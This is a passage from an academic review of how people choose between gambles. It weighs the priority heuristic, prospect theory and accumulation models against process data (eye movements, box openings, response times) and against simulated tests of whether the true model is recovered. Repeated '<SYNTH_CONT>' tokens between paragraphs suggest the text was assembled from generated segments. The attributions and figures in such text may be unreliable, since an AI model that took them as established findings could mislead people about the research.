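Recent laboratory results favour complex methods. Zhu and colleagues' neural network predicted moves in games better than every behavioural model they tried. The hybrid of BEAST and machine learning did the same for choices between gambles, and Centaur predicted better than existing models across many kinds of experiment. Katsikopoulos and Canellas suggested training neural networks on the priority heuristic because, they argued, it predicted better than prospect theory, but later tests on gambles do not support that ranking.

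These results may not hold for elections or epidemics. In a laboratory, researchers can collect tens of thousands of choices and test a model on more of the same kind, whereas presidential elections provide one new case every four years. Katsikopoulos and Canellas expect simple rules to be most competitive where conditions keep changing. The laboratory gains also came mostly from combining theory with machine learning, which the review recommends.

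### Results by domain

| Domain | Which model did better | Conditions of the test | Whose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences, costly cues | Take-the-best for up to about two-thirds of people | Cues bought one at a time, known order of validity | Chooser's |
| Inferences, free cues | Weighted adding, especially with a fitted power | Cues all visible, shares predicted in a separate experiment | Chooser's |
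| Bail decisions | Simple rules, 89% to 79% | New cases in the same courts, 3 facts against 25 | Chooser's |
| Product choice | Lexicographic at least as good for most people | Known people in a new task, order of features fitted | Chooser's |
| Active customers | Recency rule won two and tied one | Yes-or-no forecasts, gap set by managers | Forecaster's |
| Total future purchases | Fitted purchase model | Forecasts for all customers together | Forecaster's |
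| Choices over time | Direct comparison of payments, but disputed for individuals | One set of parameters for everybody, five against two | Chooser's |
| Games, group shares | Level 1 far ahead of equilibrium, neural network best | New two-by-two games, no feedback | Chooser's |
| Games, individuals | Weighted average of models | Known people in a new game | Forecaster's |
| Menus of sure options | One ranking with a few mistakes | Fit to known choices, compared with random choosers | Chooser's |

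## Checking a model against the way people decide

Researchers proposed most of the rules in the table above as methods that people use, but tested them mainly on people's choices. Two methods that lead to the same choice can still differ in how long they take, which facts a person looks at and in what order, all of which researchers can record. The records they have collected for gambles fit neither the priority heuristic nor a literal reading of CPT.

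### The argument over process data

Some economists consider such records irrelevant to their theories. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, treat economics as a science of choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, break this position down into three claims: only evidence about choices should count in testing an economic theory; two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory; and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function. If the second claim is right, a heuristic and an optimisation model that always predicted the same choice of gamble would not be rival theories.

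In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), Gul and Pesendorfer accept "psychological insights as inspiration for economic modeling", as well as experiments that challenge a model's assumptions about behaviour. They criticise researchers who appeal directly to evidence about the brain.

Dietrich and List agree that economists should not try to reduce choice to brain processes, but they reject the three claims. Sciences regularly gain new kinds of evidence as their instruments improve, and Dietrich and List see no reason why economics should be an exception. A theory can also be about more than its evidence, as when archaeologists dig up pots to find out how people lived. Similarly, choices, eye movements and spoken reports can all be evidence about how people think. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, adds that standard economics already uses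 evidence other than choices, because parts of its theories have content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

In *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, Caplin and Dean take a middle position. They accept other kinds of data, but only if researchers build new models that explicitly incorporate them, rather than using whatever measurements are available to comment on existing models. The condition is useful for psychologists too, because a model that makes no prediction about search or timing cannot be tested against data on either.

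Psychologists also have a practical reason to study the process, because a model of it can predict how choices change with the way a problem is presented. Suppose an insurer plans to print the phone's £800 replacement cost in large type. CPT contains only amounts and probabilities, so on its own it predicts no effect. A model of what people look at, and how that affects their choices, could predict one, but the prediction will be useful only if the model describes the process correctly.

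### Turning a model into predictions about process

Optimisation models do not state how a person reaches the highest value. To test them on process data, researchers usually assume the most literal method, in which the person multiplies each amount (or its value) by its probability (or weight) and adds up the results for each gamble. Pachur and colleagues compared this weighting and adding with the priority heuristic. Their method has four steps:

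1. Describe what a person who follows each model does, in order. Two gambles with two outcomes each contain eight facts, four amounts and four probabilities, and the experiment hides each fact behind a box. Under both models, the person first reads everything by opening each box once. A person who weights and adds then needs every fact equally. A person who uses the heuristic goes back only to the reasons it requires.
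2. Work out how often the person opens each kind of box. If the heuristic stops after one reason, the person opens eight boxes while reading and then reopens the two minimum gains. The minimum gains therefore account for four of ten openings, or 40%, and the maximum gains for 20%. Weighting and adding predicts 25% for each.
3. Work out how the person moves between boxes. Reading takes seven moves, one of which goes from one gamble to the other. The heuristic adds a move between the two minimum gains, so two of the eight moves, or 25%, compare the gambles on the same reason. Weighting and adding predicts one in seven, or 14%.
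4. Record what people do and calculate each model's error. Do the same for a person who opens boxes at random.

The comparison in the last step is essential because every model simplifies. A sufficiently detailed test of one model will always reveal a flaw, even if its rivals would have done worse. The random baseline is also needed, since someone who clicks at random opens every kind of box equally often, which makes equal openings weak evidence that anyone is weighing all the facts.

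### What each record measures

| Record | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | How long the whole choice takes | Which steps took up the time |
| Opened boxes | Which facts a person uncovers, how often and in what order | Facts the person remembers and does not reopen |
| Eye movements | Where a person looks, for how long and in what order | What the person thinks about while looking |
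| Pupil size | Mental effort and arousal | Which of the two has changed |
| Spoken reports | Reasons the person can put into words | Fast processes the person is unaware of |

Mouselab is the standard program for recording which boxes people open. Because people have to click to see each fact, it may encourage more deliberate thought than eye tracking does, but Pachur and colleagues cite two direct comparisons that found little systematic difference.

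In a study of spoken reports, Eduard Brandstätter and Manuela Gussmack found that the reason people mentioned most often was the one that determines the choice under the priority heuristic. In another, Edward Cokely and Colleen Kelley found that people who made the choice with the higher expected value had rarely calculated it. They said things like "$900 is a lot more than $125", or that a 30% chance "just won't happen". Both results count against deliberate arithmetic. But spoken reports cannot rule out that people combine amounts and probabilities quickly and without awareness, because they would then have no arithmetic to report.

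### Response times

If people examine reasons one at a time, a choice that requires three reasons should take longer than a choice that requires one. Brandstätter and colleagues tested this in 2006 with 121 students, who each made 40 choices. Some students saw only gains and the others only losses.

| Type of choice | Median seconds, one reason | Median seconds, three reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes per gamble | 9.3 | 10.1 |
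| Five outcomes per gamble | 10.3 | 11.8 |
| Similar expected values | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| Dissimilar expected values | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| Gains | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| Losses | 10.2 | 10.5 |

The differences in time were in the predicted direction in every row, but those for losses and for dissimilar expected values were not statistically significant. Weighting and adding predicts no difference in any row, because under that model a person always uses every fact.

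The heuristic is not the only possible explanation, however. It needs three reasons only when the minimum gains are close and so are their probabilities, which means that the gambles are alike. One of the three-reason choices was between a 5% chance of 2,500 (otherwise 550) and a 10% chance of 2,000 (otherwise 500). Any model in which people take longer over similar options also predicts a slow choice here, and the experiment did not include such a model. Fiedler and Glöckner (2012), in *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, cite two later studies in which decision times went against the heuristic. (This is Susann Fiedler, not the Fiedler who tested the heuristic's choices in 2010.)

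### Opened boxes

Johnson and colleagues used Mouselab for their 2008 critique of the priority heuristic. They ran 28 tests of the heuristic's predictions about search. Eleven results were in the predicted direction, three were in the opposite direction and 14 were not significant. They concluded that the heuristic fails to predict major features of how people acquire information.

Most of the significant results favoured the heuristic, but half of its predictions received no reliable support, so the count supports a milder conclusion. Pachur and colleagues object that one of the tested predictions does not follow from the heuristic, and that Johnson and colleagues did not test weighting and adding against the same data. Pachur's group made that comparison in two experiments published in 2013.

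In the first, 40 students in Berlin chose between gambles with similar expected values in 24 problems. The heuristic required one reason in 12 problems, two in six and three in six. The next table shows how the students moved between boxes. Cells with three figures list the results for problems requiring one, two and three reasons, in that order.

| Move | Priority heuristic | Weighting and adding | Observed |
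|---|---|---|---|
| Between an amount and its own probability | 50, 50, 42% | 57% | 36, 38, 35% |
| Other moves within a gamble | 25, 20, 25% | 29% | 19, 19, 17% |
| Between gambles on the same reason | 25, 30, 33% | 14% | 24, 23, 26% |

All nine observed figures are closer to the heuristic's predictions. The typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared difference, is about 8 percentage points for the heuristic and about 15 for both random search and weighting and adding. When Pachur and colleagues calculated errors for each person, the heuristic again did better than both, while weighting and adding was not reliably better than random search. But about a fifth of the students' moves were of a kind that neither model predicts, such as a jump from an amount in one gamble to a probability in the other.

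The heuristic did worse at predicting how often people opened the boxes. It implies 10 openings when one reason is enough, 12 for two reasons and 14 for three. The students averaged 13.2, 12.8 and 11.9, so the number fell slightly instead of rising as the heuristic predicts. Pachur and colleagues also checked ten comparisons, such as whether people opened minimum outcomes more often than maximum ones. Three results supported the heuristic, two supported weighting and adding, and five supported neither.

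The second experiment tested 40 students in Basel on 48 problems in which the heuristic and CPT predict opposite choices. In the 24 difficult problems, the two options had about equal expected values. In the 24 easy ones, the larger expected value was five to six times the smaller. The heuristic predicted 62% of choices in the difficult problems and 25% in the easy ones, while CPT predicted 38% and 75%.

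Pachur and colleagues suggest that people use something like the heuristic when a choice is difficult and make trade-offs when it is easy. The search data weakly support this. Moves between gambles on the same reason made up 22% of all moves in difficult problems and 19% in easy ones. The heuristic predicted moves more accurately than weighting and adding in the difficult problems, and about equally accurately in the easy ones. The easy choices do not show that people multiplied outcomes by probabilities, because the equiprobable rule, which ignores probabilities, also predicted 75% of them.

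Difficulty did not affect how often people opened each kind of box, and these frequencies again contradicted both models. Every problem in the second experiment took two reasons to solve with the heuristic, so the results can be compared with those for the two-reason problems in the first.

| Share of openings | Priority heuristic | Weighting and adding | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
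| Maximum outcomes | 17% | 25% | 30% | 34% |
| Minimum outcomes | 33% | 25% | 25% | 18% |
| Probabilities of the maximum | 17% | 25% | 26% | 32% |
| Probabilities of the minimum | 33% | 25% | 19% | 17% |

The minimum outcome was always zero in the second experiment, so people had little reason to reopen the boxes that contained it. That cannot explain the first experiment, in which students also opened the maximum outcomes most often.

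A researcher who reads the number of times people open a box as a measure of importance could draw the wrong conclusion. Pachur and colleagues tested whether people care most about the maximum by trying four models that put it first, including a reordered priority heuristic. None predicted choices better than chance. How often people opened a box depended on how different the two gambles were on that fact. Across the 24 problems of the first experiment, the more the maximum outcomes differed relative to the minimum ones, the more often people opened the maximum boxes relative to the minimum boxes (a correlation of 0.49). One possible reason is that a person can remember two losses of about 800 as a single fact, but has to remember 800 and 1,200 separately and may need to check them again.

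The screen layout may also affect the direction of search. Johnson and colleagues' participants searched within one gamble at a time much more than Pachur and colleagues' did. Johnson and colleagues had drawn a line between the gambles, and other studies that found mostly within-gamble search had also grouped each amount with its probability. Pachur and colleagues suspect that these features encouraged people to search within a gamble, but none of these studies varied the layout to test this. Until someone does, researchers should try more than one layout before taking the direction of search as evidence for either model.

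### Eye movements

Eye tracking removes the need to click. It records fixations, the brief stops the eye makes on one spot after another. Fixations of half a second or more tend to accompany deliberate calculation, while shorter ones tend to accompany faster, more superficial processing.

In a 2011 paper, Andreas Glöckner and Ann-Katrin Herbold used eye tracking to compare the priority heuristic with several rival models. People's search patterns, decision times and choices all counted against the heuristic. As Fiedler and Glöckner summarise the results, people's fixations were mostly short, and their gaze moved mainly within gambles. They took longer when the gambles were close in value, and they looked more at the gamble they went on to choose, especially at its most attractive outcome.

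Fiedler and Glöckner followed this up with two studies, with usable data from 21 and 36 people who each made 50 choices. The main results were these:

- People looked at 93% of the information on average.
- They made 14 moves within a gamble per choice in both studies, and five or six between gambles.
- Only 2% to 3% of fixations lasted half a second or longer.
- Each extra euro of difference between the expected values shortened the choice by 0.7 seconds in one study and 0.9 in the other.
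- People looked more often at an outcome if it was larger or more probable. Almost everyone showed both effects.
- In about the last third of the choice, people's gaze shifted towards the gamble they were about to choose.

The effect of probability and size on attention is hard to reconcile with simple heuristics. If people ignored probabilities, it is unclear why they would keep returning to the more probable outcomes. This is also a problem for the possible defence that people read everything and then ignore most of it.

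Stewart, Hermens and Matthews (2015), in *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, used simpler gambles, each with one prize and otherwise nothing, so that people saw only four numbers. They recorded the eye movements of 48 people making 75 choices each. A typical choice took 2.8 seconds and seven to eight fixations, divided almost equally among the four numbers. The priority heuristic predicts more looks at the probabilities, because both minimum gains are zero and the heuristic therefore decides every choice by the probabilities. About 60% of eye movements were within a gamble and 40% between gambles.

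The pattern of eye movements changed little from one problem to the next, or from the start of a choice to the end. When the probabilities were similar, people made more eye movements, but of the same types. This consistency is a problem for any model with separate stages, such as reading followed by calculating, because different tasks usually produce different eye movements.

Adding the eye movements to a statistical model that used only the four numbers raised the share of choices it predicted correctly from 69.5% to 79.6%. To a first approximation, people chose the gamble they looked at more often, and the size of the numbers they looked at made little difference. This shows that something other than the amounts and probabilities affects choices or reflects them, although a forecaster would have to watch the person choosing to make use of it.

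### Why slow weighting and adding fails too

Several researchers took the failures of the priority heuristic as support for the weighting-and-adding model. But the same evidence counts against that model if it is meant to describe deliberate, step-by-step calculation.

One problem is how quickly people choose. In one of Fiedler and Glöckner's choices, gamble A paid €9.30 with probability 20% and €0.40 otherwise, and gamble B paid €3.80 with probability 88% and €2.20 otherwise. These choices took about ten seconds, and few people could work out the expected values, €2.18 and €3.61, that quickly. Nearly all the eye fixations were also too short for deliberate calculation. Yet the difference in expected value predicted which gamble people chose.

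Step-by-step calculation also does not explain why people take longer to choose between gambles of nearly equal value, because multiplying 9.3 by 0.2 takes the same time whatever the other gamble is worth.

Stewart and colleagues also use the order of events to argue that people were not comparing expected values. People had usually seen all four numbers only when they were just over halfway through a choice. They could not have been comparing expected values before then, and their eye movements looked the same afterwards. The researchers' statistical model also predicted almost as well, at 69.3%, without a term that multiplied an amount by a probability. This result is weaker evidence, because the amounts ranged only from £100 to £500 and adding can approximate multiplying over a narrow range.

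None of this prevents CPT from predicting choices well as an as-if model.

### Evidence accumulation and automatic integration

Two other families of models explain how people could take many facts into account without calculating. In an evidence-accumulation model, a person gathers small pieces of evidence for one option or the other until one of them is far enough ahead. Suppose that each piece favours gamble A with probability *p*, and the person stops when one gamble leads by θ pieces. Then

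P(A) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>θ</sup>)

average number of pieces = θ(2P(A) − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

| Chance that a piece favours A | Lead required | Probability of choosing A | Average number of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 96% | 5.6 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 88% | 19.2 |

When the gambles are closer, as in the second row, the person is slower and less consistent. A person who requires a larger lead is slower but more consistent, which could explain why people in Fiedler and Glöckner's second study took longer when the average stakes were higher. The first formula is the logit choice rule with θ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) in place of ρ times the difference in value. In this model, errors and response times come from the same process, so a researcher does not have to add a choice rule afterwards.

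Accumulation models differ in what counts as a piece of evidence. In decision field theory, the person imagines possible outcomes one at a time, the more probable ones more often, and adds up the feelings they produce. In decision by sampling, the person repeatedly compares two amounts or two probabilities and counts how many comparisons each gamble wins. In the attentional drift-diffusion model, evidence for an option builds up faster while the person is looking at it.

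Automatic-integration models assume that people combine many facts quickly and without effort. They include decision field theory and parallel constraint satisfaction. In parallel constraint satisfaction, the gambles and their outcomes form a network whose links reflect the probabilities. As activation spreads through the network, facts that support the leading gamble become more active and facts that support the other gamble become less active. The process ends when the network settles on one gamble.

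Fiedler and Glöckner compared predictions from these models with their results.

| Finding | Priority heuristic | Slow weighting and adding | Decision field theory | Parallel constraint satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close choices take longer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| More looks at more probable outcomes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| More looks at larger outcomes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gaze shifts to the chosen gamble | No | No | No | Yes |
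| Mostly moves within a gamble | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pupils widen during the choice | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |

The automatic models did better, but the comparison in the table somewhat favours them. Fiedler and Glöckner had to derive some of the predictions themselves, and Glöckner had helped to develop parallel constraint satisfaction. Also, a model that makes no prediction about the direction of search cannot be wrong about it. Fiedler and Glöckner make this criticism too, and call for models that specify how people search.

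The shift of gaze is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it need not mean that people look more at a gamble because they are starting to prefer it. Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart showed by simulation that the shift appears even when gaze is random, provided that evidence builds up faster for whichever option the person is looking at. A person stops when one option is far enough ahead, so the last few looks before a choice are usually at the winner. To find out whether looking causes choosing, researchers have to control where people look. When one experiment made people look at a food three times as often as its alternative, they became about 10% more likely to choose it. Looking therefore has a small effect, at least on choices between snacks.

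The models still have gaps. Stewart and colleagues found that decision field theory, decision by sampling and parallel constraint satisfaction each conflicted with some of their results. Decision field theory typically needs hundreds of imagined outcomes per choice, while people made fewer than eight fixations. If people imagine the outcomes after they stop looking, eye movements cannot test that process, and the theory becomes an as-if model in that respect. Pachur and colleagues noted in 2013 that it was unclear how the automatic models could produce several classic patterns of choice that CPT and the priority heuristic were known to explain. In one of these patterns, people tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and to take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely.

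### Classifying one person from several measures

Most of these results are averages over a group. A researcher who wants to know how one person decides can combine that person's choices with response times and ratings of confidence. This helps when two strategies predict the same choices. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each strategy, predict the choice in every problem, and predict which problems will be slow and which will leave the person unsure. Under the priority heuristic, time depends on the number of reasons. Under an accumulation model, a close choice should be slow and leave the person less confident.
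2. Calculate how probable the person's choices are under each strategy, allowing for a constant error rate.
3. Do the same for the times and confidence ratings, by assuming that they vary around the predicted values according to a normal distribution. Researchers usually take the logarithm of response times first, because a few very slow answers would otherwise dominate.
4. Multiply the three probabilities for each strategy, penalise any additional free parameters (for example with the BIC), and choose the strategy with the best result.

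Suppose a person answers 20 problems and both strategies match 16 of the choices, so the choices cannot distinguish between them. In ten of the problems, the heuristic needs three reasons but the gambles are far apart in overall value. In the other ten, it needs one reason but the gambles are close. The heuristic predicts that the first ten will take longer, by 0.2 on the logarithmic scale (about 22%), and the accumulation model predicts that they will be faster by the same amount. If the person does take 0.2 longer on the first ten, and single answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, the response times are about 12 times as probable under the heuristic as under the accumulation model. If the confidence ratings also favour the heuristic by 3 to 1, the combined evidence is about 36 to 1.

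Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the measures are independent once the strategy is known. People tend to be more confident in answers they reach quickly, so part of the evidence from confidence may repeat the evidence from time, and the true ratio would then be lower than 36 to 1. The method also always selects a strategy from the list, even if the person uses none of them. The researcher should therefore include random guessing as a candidate and check that the selected strategy predicts times and ratings in problems not used for the classification.

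## When both kinds of model fit the same choices

Response times and eye movements can separate two models that predict the same choices, but most data sets contain only the choices. A good fit for CPT does not show that people weighted and added the outcomes, because CPT can reproduce much of what a simple rule predicts. Likewise, a large enough collection of simple rules will match the choices of someone who weighs everything, so a good fit does not show that people used those rules. Researchers can measure the risk of either mistake by generating choices from a known model and checking which model fits them best.

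### How CPT reproduces a rule that ignores probabilities

When a gamble has two possible gains, CPT gives the larger one the weight *w*(*p*) and the smaller one the weight 1 − *w*(*p*). If *w*(*p*) is near 0 for almost every probability, nearly all the weight falls on the smaller gain, so CPT predicts that people will choose the gamble with the higher minimum, as minimax does. If *w*(*p*) is near 1 for almost every probability, CPT predicts that they will choose the gamble with the higher maximum, as the maximax rule does.

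To see how far this goes, Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017), in *How the twain can meet*, worked out what five heuristics would choose in 180 randomly generated problems. They then fitted CPT to each heuristic's choices as if a person had made them. Their weighting function has two parameters:

*w*(*p*) / (1 − *w*(*p*)) = δ × (*p* / (1 − *p*))<sup>γ</sup>

The parameter γ measures sensitivity to probability, and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. When both are 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is 0, every probability gets the same weight.

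For minimax, the estimates for gains were γ = 0.11 and δ = 0.04. These give a 10% chance a weight of 0.03 and a 90% chance a weight of only 0.05. Consider a choice between a 90% chance of 100 (otherwise 10) and an even chance of 30 or 20. CPT gives the first gamble a value of 11.6 and the second a value of 16.5. It therefore predicts the second, as minimax does, although the first has an expected value of 91 and the second 25.

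The next table shows the estimates for all five heuristics. The least-likely heuristic chooses the gamble whose worst outcome is less probable.

| Heuristic | Sensitivity to probability (γ) | δ for gains | δ for losses | Exponent of value (α) | Choices CPT reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0.11 | 0.04 | 4.77 | 0.93 | 91% |
| Maximax | 0.10 | 4.76 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Priority heuristic | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 73% |
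| Least-likely | 0.90 | 2.81 | 2.89 | 0.04 | 63% |
| Most-likely | 0.96 | 1.72 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 59% |

Each rule produces a different pattern of CPT parameter estimates. Sensitivity to probability is low for the two rules that ignore probabilities and close to 1 for the two that always use them. The least-likely heuristic never bases a choice on amounts, and its exponent of 0.04 gives all amounts nearly the same value. The loss-aversion parameter, λ, was less informative. Its estimate was 3.19 for maximax and 2.48 for minimax, although maximax uses only the best outcomes. The researchers had followed the usual practice of not letting λ fall below 1, so it could not reflect a preference for chasing gains, which appeared in the two values of δ instead.

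CPT reproduces minimax and maximax well because minimax choices depend only on the worst outcome and maximax choices only on the best, and the weighting function can put nearly all the weight on either one. Choices made by the most-likely heuristic depend on the most likely outcome, which is sometimes the better one and sometimes the worse one, so no single weighting function works. Outside the laboratory, however, large prizes are usually less likely than small ones. When Pachur and colleagues used problems with this pattern, the share of the most-likely heuristic's choices that CPT reproduced rose from 59% to 95%.

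### Testing whether the true model wins

A model that reproduces 91% of minimax's choices might beat minimax on its own data. A recovery test shows how often this happens. Researchers can run one before they collect any data:

1. Simulate one person's choices from one of the models, using the problems planned for the experiment.
2. Add noise, for example by reversing a random share of the choices.
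3. Fit every candidate model to the simulated choices, include random guessing as a candidate, and record the winner.
4. Repeat this many times for each model and for several levels of noise. Count how often the true model wins and which model wins when it does not.

Pachur and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each of the five heuristics and for CPT with published parameter values. When they reversed up to a third of the choices, the true model won every time. The next table shows the results with more noise.

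| Choices reversed | Heuristics that won on their own choices | CPT won on its own choices | Guessing won on CPT's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | at least 99% | 79% | 5% |
| 40% | 91–99% | 28% | 46% |
| 42% | 80–95% | 16% | 57% |

CPT, the flexible model, lost more often than it should have because the scoring method penalises flexibility, as a Bayes factor does, so CPT needs clear data to win. With the BIC instead, CPT won too often on choices that other models had generated once the noise reached about 43%. A study of noisy data should therefore report a recovery test for the scoring method it used.

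Most people are more consistent than this. If each answer has the same independent chance of being a slip, the 10% to 30% of changed answers that Stott found imply a chance of about 5% to 18%, well within the range where recovery was perfect. But the simulated people answered 180 problems and never changed their rule, and the true model was always among the candidates. A study with 40 problems, or with people who switch rules, could recover the true model much less often.

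The researchers also tested whether CPT's parameters alone reveal the rule. They fixed CPT at each heuristic's pattern of estimates and checked which pattern best fitted new simulated choices. The method was perfectly accurate without noise but quickly became much less accurate as noise increased. With 8% of choices reversed, it recognised minimax in 36% of cases and maximax in fewer than 1%. A pattern of parameters can suggest which rule to test, but a researcher should then fit that rule directly.

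### What the parameters say about a person

Researchers often treat CPT's parameters as tastes. They take a low γ to mean that a person has a distorted sense of probability, and a high λ to mean that a person dislikes losses. If the parameters do measure tastes, they should not depend on which problems the researcher chose.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2013), in *How Does Prospect Theory Reflect Heuristics' Probability Sensitivity in Risky Choice?*, showed that γ can depend on how often a heuristic uses probabilities. They simulated the priority heuristic on three sets of 180 problems. Minimum outcomes settled 75%, 50% and 25% of choices in the three sets, and probabilities settled the rest. CPT's estimates of γ were 0.32, 0.50 and 1.00, respectively. The heuristic was the same throughout, but a researcher comparing the estimates would conclude that the simulated person had become three times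 as sensitive to probability.

A study of 80 students in Basel shows how this affects conclusions about real people. Pachur and colleagues asked the students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine, such as dizziness or memory loss. The students then made 44 hypothetical choices between medicines that might cause these side effects, and 44 between gambles that might lose them the equivalent amounts of money.

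| | Money | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to probability (γ) | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Height of the weighting function (δ) | 1.54 | 4.53 |
| People who best fitted expected value | 91% | 51% |
| People who best fitted minimax | 5% | 36% |

If we read the first two rows as measures of people's tastes, they suggest that people are more cautious about side effects and less sensitive to their probability. Another explanation, based on the last two rows, is that about a third of people ignore these probabilities altogether. Under the first explanation, the estimates for medicines imply that lowering the risk of a side effect from 5% to 1% lowers its weight from 0.64 to 0.51, so everybody should be somewhat reassured. Under the second, the lower risk will not affect the choices of the third of people who use minimax.

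The study does not settle which explanation is right, because it compared only expected value, minimax and guessing. Someone with a very flat weighting function who still responded a little to probabilities would probably count as a minimax user. Asking the same people about several levels of risk for the same side effect would be a more direct test.

The parameters are still useful as measurements. In a separate study that recorded which boxes people opened, Pachur and other colleagues found that people with a lower γ spent less time looking at probabilities. A low γ can therefore be a sign of inattention to probabilities. A researcher who wants to interpret it as a preference should estimate it from two different sets of problems and check that it stays about the same.

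### Toolbox models and the danger of too many tools

So far, each simulated person has used one rule throughout. In a toolbox model, a person has several strategies and uses different ones on different occasions. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, describe such a model as a weighted mixture:

P(choice) = β<sub>1</sub> P(choice | strategy 1) + … + β<sub>*J*</sub> P(choice | strategy *J*)

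The weights β are the probabilities of using each strategy, and they add up to 1. A toolbox of *J* strategies therefore has *J* − 1 free weights, and each strategy may also have its own error rate.

A mixture of strategies can look just like one strategy with many errors. Suppose a person uses take-the-best 70% of the time and weighted adding 30% of the time. If a researcher asks only questions on which the two disagree, the answers will look like those of someone who always uses take-the-best but makes an error 30% of the time. The researcher can distinguish the two explanations by adding questions on which the strategies agree. Someone who switches strategies will still give the predicted answer to those questions, but someone who makes errors will give a different answer about 30% of the time.

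For example, suppose a person answers 30 questions on which the strategies agree and 30 on which they disagree. The person gives the predicted answer to 27 of the first 30 and follows take-the-best on 20 of the second 30. With the best-fitting parameters, these answers are about 12 times as probable under the toolbox as under take-the-best with one error rate. The Bayes factor, which takes account of the toolbox's additional parameter, is just under 4 to 1 in the toolbox's favour if all mixtures, and all error rates up to 50%, are equally plausible in advance.

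Scheibehenne and colleagues recommend the Bayes factor because of what they call "strategy sprawl", the risk that a toolbox with enough tools will fit anything. At the extreme, a researcher could assume a separate strategy for every person and situation. Even rules without parameters create this risk. A person who answers ten questions at random has a 5% chance of matching a given rule at least eight times. With 20 rules whose predictions are unrelated, there is a 68% chance that at least one matches that well.

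A larger toolbox allows more mixtures, so the Bayes factor penalises it. The Bayes factor can also penalise flexibility that a count of parameters misses. Scheibehenne and colleagues give the example of two classic laws from research on perception, which relate the strength of a stimulus, such as the loudness of a sound, to how strong it feels. Both laws have two parameters, so the BIC would penalise them equally, but one allows only a curve that flattens out, while the other also allows a curve that gets steeper.

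This method compares toolboxes whose contents the researcher has already listed. It cannot help if the researcher adds a rule after seeing where the existing rules failed and then tests the new toolbox on the same data. The weights also don't show when a person uses each strategy. Predicting choices in a new situation requires a theory of how people select strategies, such as Rieskamp and Otto's theory that people learn which strategy works best.

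### Do choices concentrate on a few rules?

Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, avoids fitting a toolbox and asks instead how few simple rules could account for a person's choices. The library contains eight rules without free parameters:

- Worst case: choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
- Best case: choose the gamble with the higher maximum.
- Most likely: choose the gamble with the higher most likely outcome.
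- Salience: compare every outcome of one gamble with every outcome of the other, find the pair with the largest difference in proportion to its size, and choose the gamble that is better in that pair.
- Regret: choose the gamble that could fall short of the other by less.
- Disappointment: avoid the gamble with the larger proportional drop from its most likely outcome to a worse one.
- Left: always choose the option on the left.
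- Right: always choose the option on the right.

The regret rule chooses the gamble with the smaller maximum shortfall against the other. Gamble A's maximum shortfall is B's maximum minus A's minimum, and B's is A's maximum minus B's minimum. The rule is therefore equivalent to adding each gamble's minimum and maximum and choosing the higher total. For gambles with two outcomes, this is the equiprobable rule.

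Seror assigns each choice to one of the rules that recommend it, in the way that most concentrates the choices on a few rules. The index is the sum of the rules' squared shares of the choices. Suppose a person chooses the left option in six problems out of ten. The left and right rules can account for all ten choices, with an index of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the most-likely rule matches eight of the choices and the other two are both on the left, the index rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

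The left and right rules can together account for any set of choices, so each person's index has a floor that depends on how often they chose the left option. Only the excess above this floor is evidence for the other six rules. The main data came from 686 people in the 2018 prediction competition, each with at least 400 choices made after feedback. Their index averaged 0.545 and their floor 0.517, so the mean excess was 0.028. Salience alone preserved about 40% of the excess. Adding the most-likely rule raised this to about 71%, and adding regret as well raised it to about 82%.

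An excess could also arise by chance if people maximise utility with some error. To check this, Seror fitted several models to each person, simulated 500 sets of choices from each fitted model and calculated the index for each set. The test rejects a model for a person if their own index is higher than about 95% of the simulated ones. It rejected expected value for 73.5% of people, expected utility for 64.4% and CPT for 61.5%. BEAST, which Seror used with its published parameters, did better, but the test still rejected it for 52.9%.

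These rates seem to show that most people rely on a few rules, but Seror also reports several checks that weaken the result.

| Data and test | Mean excess | People who rejected CPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 competition, same problems in every simulation | 0.028 | 61.5% |
| 2018 competition, problems also drawn at random | 0.028 | 22.7% |
| 2015 competition | 0.006 | 52.0% |
| 139 people, 70 one-off choices each | 0.015 | 14.4% |

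In the second row, each simulation used a random selection of the person's problems, as if the experiment could have contained different ones. The drop to 22.7% means that much of the evidence depends on which problems the experiment used. In the experiment with one-off choices, a utility model that allowed each person a different reference point for gains and losses was rejected for only 1.4% of people. A utility model with the right reference points can therefore produce almost all the concentration in those data.

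The rejection rate also does not follow the excess closely. In the 2015 data there was almost no excess, but CPT was still rejected for about half the people. The same was true of the quarter of people in the 2018 data with the lowest excess. A rejection therefore shows that CPT with independent errors misses something about a person's choices, but what it misses need not be reliance on a few rules. Seror also did not fit BEAST to individuals, so it may have been rejected for some people only because they differ from the average. Seror does not claim that the index identifies the rules people actually use.

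### Letting the mixture change with the problem

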